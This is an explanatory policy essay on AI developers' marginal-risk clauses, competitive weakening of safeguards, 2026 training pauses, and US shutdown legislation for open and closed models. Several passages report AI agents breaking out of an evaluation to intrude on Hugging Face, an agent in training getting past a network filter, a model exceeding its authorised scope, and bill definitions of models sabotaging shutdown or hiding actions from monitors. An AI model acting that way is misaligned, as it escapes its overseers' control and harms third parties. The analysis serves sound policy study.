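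The standard can also fall when no developer has lowered its safeguards, because developers can't see one another's safeguards clearly. Some safeguards act during training and don't show in a model's answers, and companies keep others secret. Williams and colleagues say that developers also seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating their own. Suppose a company and its nine rivals all block 90% of dangerous requests, and the company's estimates of its rivals' rates are typically about five percentage points too high or too low. The lowest of the nine estimates will average about 83%. If the company matches that estimate, it will lower its own rate by about seven points because of measurement error.

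OpenAI addresses this problem by requiring rigorous confirmation, but none of the frameworks that Williams and colleagues studied explains how a company would obtain it.

### How small increases add up

The second mechanism, the build-up of small additions to risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about, does not require any developer to defect. Suppose ten developers each take one small step a month, and each step raises the total risk by 1%. After a year, the 120 steps would more than triple the risk (1.01^120 ≈ 3.3).

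One developer taking the same steps would raise the risk by only 13% in a year. For the whole industry to stay within 13%, each of the ten developers could add only about 0.1% a month. Limiting the size of each step therefore does little unless somebody also limits how often developers take steps and divides the total among them. No company can do this alone, because it doesn't control how many steps the others take.

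Whether anybody notices the rise in total risk depends on the baseline developers use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, an academic paper on developers' safety policies, contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. In the example above, a developer using the second kind reports a 1% increase every month, while one using the fixed baseline reports a 230% increase by the end of the year. The paper finds that developers don't consistently specify which kind they mean. It recommends that they specify it and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

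Anthropic uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI of 2023, so the threshold won't rise as other developers release stronger models. But the marginal argument for going ahead after a model crosses that threshold uses a moving baseline, because it depends on what other developers' models can do now.

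To estimate what difference its decision will make, a developer needs to compare the risk with a baseline that is updated as other developers' models change. It also needs a fixed baseline to tell whether the total risk has become intolerable.

### Krueger's objection and the replies to it

David Krueger, an AI researcher, rejects the marginal standard for risks to everyone's lives. He imagines a laboratory so badly run that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. He argues that the laboratory doesn't become acceptable when another equally careless one opens.

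Williams and colleagues note that biologists sometimes judge a risk by how much it adds to existing risks. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the risk from one more to be relatively low. But those laboratories are strictly supervised, and AI developers mostly are not. The precedent is therefore a better argument for letting regulators judge risk this way than for letting companies do so for their own products.

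Krueger also argued that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's share of the total risk should be between a tenth and a third. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

A reader replied that one developer adds far less than its share of the risk when catastrophe is likely anyway. In the reader's example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to do so has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The third developer accounts for less than three percentage points of the 89% total risk. Krueger accepted that his estimate was naive and would be more accurate where the risks were smaller, but added that extra competitors may encourage everyone to take more risks.

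He then pointed out that a developer with such a high chance of killing everyone, itself included, would hardly want to go first even if it had no rivals. That makes the situation like a stag hunt, a game theory example in which hunters do best if they all hunt a stag together, but any hunter who doubts the others will settle for catching a hare alone. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, so developers would need somebody to punish defectors. Developers in a stag hunt instead need good evidence that the others are holding back, which makes outside inspection much more valuable.

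Another reader objected that people work on advanced AI because they think their involvement improves the chances of a good outcome, not because they think their marginal risk is small. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the acceptance of marginal risk as an institutional standard, not anyone's personal motives. Anthropic's policy contains both ideas, since it includes the concern that if careful developers paused, they would lose the ability to do safety research while careless ones set the pace.

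### The case for relaxing when others do

A safeguard that only one company adopts can greatly inconvenience honest users and protect hardly anyone. For example, the new filter on Fable 5 hindered ordinary programmers, some of whom may move to a company with fewer safeguards. Google's framework similarly says that certain safeguards are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

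Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's rewrite of its policy rather negatively but came to see it more favourably. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. Pausing might have left it behind, and using its escape clause instead would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also report Anthropic's view that strict requirements gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They concluded that it was better for Anthropic to describe its limits honestly than to make a promise it would not keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also approved of Anthropic's honesty but criticised it for giving up firm commitments.

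Williams and Freund point out that an actual pause would have shown the public and governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Under a weaker commitment, honestly reporting a high risk and defending the decision to go ahead will not have the same effect.

A marginal-risk clause might even discourage other developers from weakening their safeguards, since a company that does so to win customers has less to gain if it expects its rivals to match it within weeks. But the clause would deter only developers competing for those customers. One that gives its model away to sell cloud computing or chips may not care whether OpenAI loosens its filters in response.

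The commercial pressure to relax safeguards can also be weaker than companies assume. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff and helps a company influence regulation. But safety monitoring can count against a product for buyers that care more about data privacy, such as the utility that cancelled its test of Fable.

### Whether companies have followed one another

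The clauses spread quickly. Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published comparable language in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. The sequence looks like imitation, though Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no earlier commitments to weaken because these were their first frameworks. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, may have influenced the later texts but not Anthropic's, which predates it.

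There seems to be no public case of a company formally invoking its clause to lower a safeguard. OpenAI would have to announce such a step, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't taken one. Google's framework doesn't require an announcement about its comparison with other developers, and Meta's test could lower a model's rating because of a rival's model without anyone outside the company knowing why. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

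Anthropic's rewrite of its commitments is the clearest relaxation, and the company attributed it to competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. Anthropic gave up the pledge because of what rivals might do, so a clause can affect a developer's decisions before anyone triggers it.

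Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The evidence from the following months is mixed but mildly reassuring. Google's April revision kept the marginal comparison but added a lower set of thresholds, so it would assess some models earlier. In September 2025, Google had also deleted a sentence that made its adoption of the protocols depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI was still relying on its 2025 framework in May.

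Standards can also slip without pressure from a rival. Anthropic revised its threshold for biological weapons in May 2026, saying the change would better match the threat. In July it revised its threshold for automated research, saying this would settle a point raised in discussion by making clear that steady or slowing overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi complains that the biological threshold now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. He expects any leading developer to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. But he expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release.

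### Restraint in the second half of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work in the months after July 2026, when Kimi K3 and then GLM-5.3 came out. If comparable open models made developers give up on safeguards, it should have happened then.

| Month in 2026 | What the company held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th | The break-in at Hugging Face |
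| August | Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its own models' break-ins during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training got past a network filter |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

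These decisions are good evidence that both companies saw value in stopping, because a company that stops training loses time and probably money, and OpenAI also gave up a product launch. OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards.

These cases are weaker evidence about marginal-risk clauses, because the danger came from the companies' own models, and rivals' open models matter much less to that kind of danger. A better test would be whether a company kept a costly filter against hackers for months after an open model had made the help it blocks freely available. OpenAI's wider release of GPT-5.6 Cyber in November suggests that developers do loosen safeguards when rivals do, but OpenAI didn't present it as a response to a rival, and buyers still needed approval.

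The companies also had other reasons for caution, such as the threat of lawsuits or of another order like the one in June. The restraint was not a general halt, since OpenAI launched other models that autumn, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gray Swan has tested a GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's decision not to release an internal model is harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company did not plan to release Model 2, which appeared more powerful than Mythos, but was not slowing its AI development broadly. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be too dangerous to release, might help competitors advance, or might be specialised for Anthropic's own work. Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Keeping it private prevents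 outsiders from misusing it, but Anthropic still uses it internally, where it could affect the development of its successors if it misbehaves.

In the same risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent break-ins. It gave both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers exist. Readers can therefore judge the total risk, though Anthropic still produces the estimates.

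In September the companies began to match each other's precautions. On the 12th, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed with the essay's main point and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

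Developers in a stag hunt should behave this way, with one making a visible commitment and another joining it. Anthropic's policy already includes a milder version, a promise to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at comparable cost. Evaluators could also check whether a rival's safeguards really are weaker before anyone relaxes in response, a step the frameworks leave unexplained. But a promise to admit evaluators requires little of a developer until they arrive, and its value depends on what they can see and publish. Anthropic's commitment to coordinate the pace of progress, which would be the most demanding part, is not unilateral.

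### Pressure from open models and from closed rivals

Most of the direct pressure on these commitments has come from other companies at the frontier. The "highly capable" models in Anthropic's promises would be able to replace a whole research staff, and the developers most likely to build them first keep their best weights private. Open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking in 2026, so a two-week pause would use up only about a tenth of even a four-month lead. But OpenAI could lose its lead over a closed rival only a few weeks behind if it paused for that long.

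That is also why the September pledges could work between Anthropic and OpenAI. Each can watch what the other does, and either can restore a safeguard it has dropped. If a closed developer breaks its pledge and later repairs its filters, the developers that were comparing themselves with it can raise their standards again too.

An open-weight release can't be undone, so any company that uses one as its baseline has a permanent reason to weaken its own safeguards. An open developer therefore has to exercise restraint before release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues accept this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They recommend that open developers treat a capability as dangerous at a lower level than closed developers would. If Z.ai applies that rule to its next model, its closed rivals will have to wait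 longer for an open model that they can cite as a reason to relax their safeguards.

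## Shutdown laws that bind only those who kept the switch

A law can require a developer to be able to shut its model down, but the developer can comply only for the copies it controls. A duty covering every copy would make it unlawful to publish the weights of a powerful model. If the duty covers only the copies a developer controls, developers may be able to escape it by publishing their weights, and the law burdens only those that kept the ability to shut their models down.

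California's legislature faced this problem in 2024, and two bills in the US House of Representatives raised it again in July 2026.

### How SB 1047 treated copies

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Critics of an early version feared that this meant shutting down copies other people had downloaded. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, amended it to limit the duty to training runs, models and modified versions that the developer controlled.

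Under the amendment, open developers would still have had to follow the rest of SB 1047, which forbade releasing a covered model, openly or otherwise, if this created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

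### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill applies to a company that operates an AI system, or a product built on one, whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service "or other similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

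The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. Each company would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling, disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version. The bill calls these "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023.

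The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor. They also include behaviour the developer or operator didn't intend, if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. A model's pursuit of a goal nobody intended can count even if it does no damage. Nothing that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts.

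A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would run to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, calls the larger fine highly affordable for a company that would otherwise have to stop serving its model. That fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning much more from one model might prefer to pay. The Attorney General could also ask a court to make the company comply.

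The bill has support from both parties but had not become law by December 2026. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, joined Lieu in October in backing a kill-switch requirement. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

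### Whether the Act exempts open models

Mowshowitz writes that open models are "exempt three times over", since they can't have a kill switch and the bill covers only hosted models. He is right about downloaded copies and about developers that only publish weights. Such developers offer no API or hosted service and earn little directly from the model. A lawyer could argue that a download page is a "similar mechanism", but APIs and hosted services give access to a running model, while someone who uses a download page gets the model itself.

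Some open models would also fall below the cost threshold. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time, which would cost $21 million even at $10 an hour, well above the usual rental price. Counting OpenAI's earlier experiments might raise the figure, but it would have to rise almost fivefold to reach the threshold.

The exemption is partial, however, because the duty falls on whoever runs a model as a service. A developer that publishes its weights and also sells access to the same model would be covered if those sales reached $500 million. A cloud company that earned that much from somebody else's open model would be covered too. But if 20 companies each earned $40 million from hosting the same open model, none would be covered, even though they earned $800 million together.

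The Kill Switch Act is less clear about what a covered company would have to do about copies it doesn't run. It requires the ability to shut down the "technology", whereas SB 1047 limited the duty to models "controlled by" the developer. Read literally, the Act would be impossible to comply with for a company that hosted a model and also published it, because the company couldn't shut down the downloaded copies. Google would have the same difficulty with its air-gapped copies of Gemini. The department could settle this in its rules by counting only copies that a company operates.

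The department would also have to update the bill's main definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how developers make model weights available. It might use these updates to explicitly exempt open models or to cover their developers. Mowshowitz expects supporters of open models to fear the second possibility, since these developers couldn't comply. He replies that a government that wanted to ban open models would already have other ways to do so.

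### How strong the reason to publish would be

Publishing the weights would free a company from the duty only if it also stopped selling access to the model, or sold very little. For most closed developers that would be a bad bargain. Suppose a company makes 200 units of profit a year from a closed model, and complying with the Act costs it 10. If it could make 60 by giving the model away and selling something else, it would keep the model closed and comply, because 190 is still far more than 60. The Act would change the decision only of a company that could already make between 190 and 200 by publishing. (These numbers are made up.)

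The risk of a shutdown order makes staying closed only slightly less attractive. The order against Fable 5 lasted about 18 days, or 5% of a year. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can already do most of what the Act requires, so compliance should cost them little. A company that sells isolated copies might lose the most, if the rules covered them.

A company that makes its money from chips may have reason to publish model weights with or without the Act. For such companies, the Act mostly leaves an existing incentive in place.

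### Whether the Act would stop an emergency

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a break-in. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety, and considers a government kill switch for a communications technology extraordinarily dangerous if officials abuse it.

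July's events support his first point. OpenAI did not connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after it ended, and the Act would then have given the company 15 more days to report it. An order can work quickly when officials already know about the danger, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within five hours of the order. But the bill doesn't require companies to monitor their models. Bill Gates told Politico that a kill switch is "not enough" and that companies need continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

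The sponsors say their bill addresses the problems behind the July break-in and the June order, both of which Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) cites. As worded, the bill might not have applied to either. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, points out that the break-in began in an evaluation, and the bill excludes structured testing. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The government issued the June order in response to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and nobody had shown that the model had caused any of the incidents the bill lists.

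The revenue test creates another gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so neither had earned anything in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, neither company would have been covered for its new model before January 2027. Mowshowitz expects Congress to correct this, since he considers a model's first day its most dangerous.

Thierer also objects that the duty would put American companies at a disadvantage because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. Supporters can answer that the law would bind the right companies, since the incidents so far came from American companies' closed models. Both incidents that Lieu's office cites involved closed models, though his office doesn't make this argument. The pattern may not last. People are also more likely to learn about accidents with closed models, because a developer can search its own records,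 while nobody monitors most private copies of an open model.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies, not the government, to control the switch. Congress could meet his objection by still requiring companies to have a switch but dropping the emergency orders. That would also remove much of the danger of abuse, but a company could still refuse to act, as officials accused Anthropic of doing in June.

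### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with open models more directly. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on the same day. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the danger continued.

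The power covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. "Deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so the Secretary could forbid a developer to publish its weights. If the Secretary acted first, the developer could not escape the power by publishing them.

After publication, an order would do much less. It would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It would not bind a stranger running a downloaded copy at home.

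| Who has the model | Duty under the Kill Switch Act | Reach of a FRONTIER order |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developer selling access | Yes, above the thresholds | Full |
| Developer that only publishes weights | No | Can forbid publication, but not recall copies |
| Developer that publishes and also sells access | Yes for the service, if it earns enough; unclear for other copies | Can stop the service, but not recall copies |
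| Independent cloud company hosting the open model | Yes, if it earns enough from that model | Only if it acts in concert with the developer |
| Private person with a downloaded copy | No | Only if they act in concert with the developer |

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". A closed developer could therefore argue that its model falls outside the definition once an open model gives the same help for free. Another clause weakens that argument, because it excludes information only if people can already get it from something other than an AI model of this kind. A court would have to decide how to reconcile the two clauses. For models that carry out cyberattacks without human oversight or evade their developer's control, the definition makes no comparison with what is publicly available, so a developer could not use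 rivals' open models as a defence.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, estimates that the requirement applies to about five companies. A smaller developer about to publish a dangerous model would have no such assessor, although early warning matters most before an open release.

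According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the bill by December and might go ahead without Obernolte. The changes described in the roundup concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build new models, not the emergency orders.

### Safety tests for closed models only

The Trump administration has moved toward treating open models more leniently. In June 2026 the President ordered a voluntary programme for testing models with advanced hacking abilities before release. On 4 August officials told developers that they would not test open-weight models under the programme, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, a Reuters report citing two unnamed sources. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*, carrying Bloomberg's account,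 says the decision covers Chinese models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describes an exemption for American models and adds that officials could review open models later if their abilities increase sharply. The government had not published the rules, but a general exemption for open models would fit all three reports.

Exempting Chinese developers from a voluntary American test loses little, since they could have declined it. The US government can also test any open model after its release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The exemption is harder to justify for American developers, because a test before release is the last chance to correct an open model.

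The exemption was a setback for Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. The same day, five Democratic senators warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on the most advanced American models while Chinese alternatives seem cheaper and more predictable. The senators want permanent tests for those American models. Developers of closed models can reasonably complain that the tests favour rivals whose models are harder to control.

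### Limits on open release

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports the Kill Switch Act because advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch". Taken literally, this would rule out publishing the weights of any advanced model. The Act doesn't go that far, but others propose limits on open releases above some threshold.

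*Beyond the Binary* (2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes releasing models in tiers. Developers would publish a powerful model only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody could deploy such a model unless its developer complied, and the penalty would be $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). The bill's definition of "deploy" expressly includes releasing an open-source system (bill text, Congress.wiki).

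Mowshowitz argues that a law can't both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides.

Such a limit would also make one developer's restraint worth more. In the misuse formula, if 80% of misusers switch to an open model that is 80% as useful to them, withdrawing the closed model prevents 36% of the harm. If a limit on open releases meant the best available substitute was only 50% as useful, the same withdrawal would prevent 60%.

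But an American limit would not have had that effect in 2026, because the open models closest to the best closed ones, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, were Chinese, and people in America could have kept downloading them. The government could order American hosting sites to remove the files, but someone determined to misuse a model could use a foreign site. Chinese developers might accept limits of their own, since Z.ai has already delayed a release for safety work, though Guthrie doubts that China would stop developing AI.

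Choosing a threshold is also hard. Computing power is easy to count, but a threshold based on it misses models that become dangerous with little of it. Training gpt-oss-120b would have taken less than a fifth of 10^26 operations even if its chips had run at full speed throughout. A threshold based on ability would be more accurate, but developers and governments would have to agree on the tests, and Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025. Supporters of open models fear that regulators will tighten any threshold later. This is possible under the Kill Switch Act, but the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so it would cover fewer models over time as training becomes more efficient.

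A limit on open models would also take capable models away from the researchers and defenders who use them, and leave more power with a few closed companies. The current administration seems more interested in helping open models than in limiting them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to block a release. Mowshowitz's newsletter relays a report that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, had met several developers to discuss how American open models could catch up with China's.

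Foreign releases are a weaker objection when the concern is loss of control, because a Chinese open model doesn't make an American one less likely to act against its users' intentions. An American limit could therefore prevent that kind of harm even if China never adopted one.
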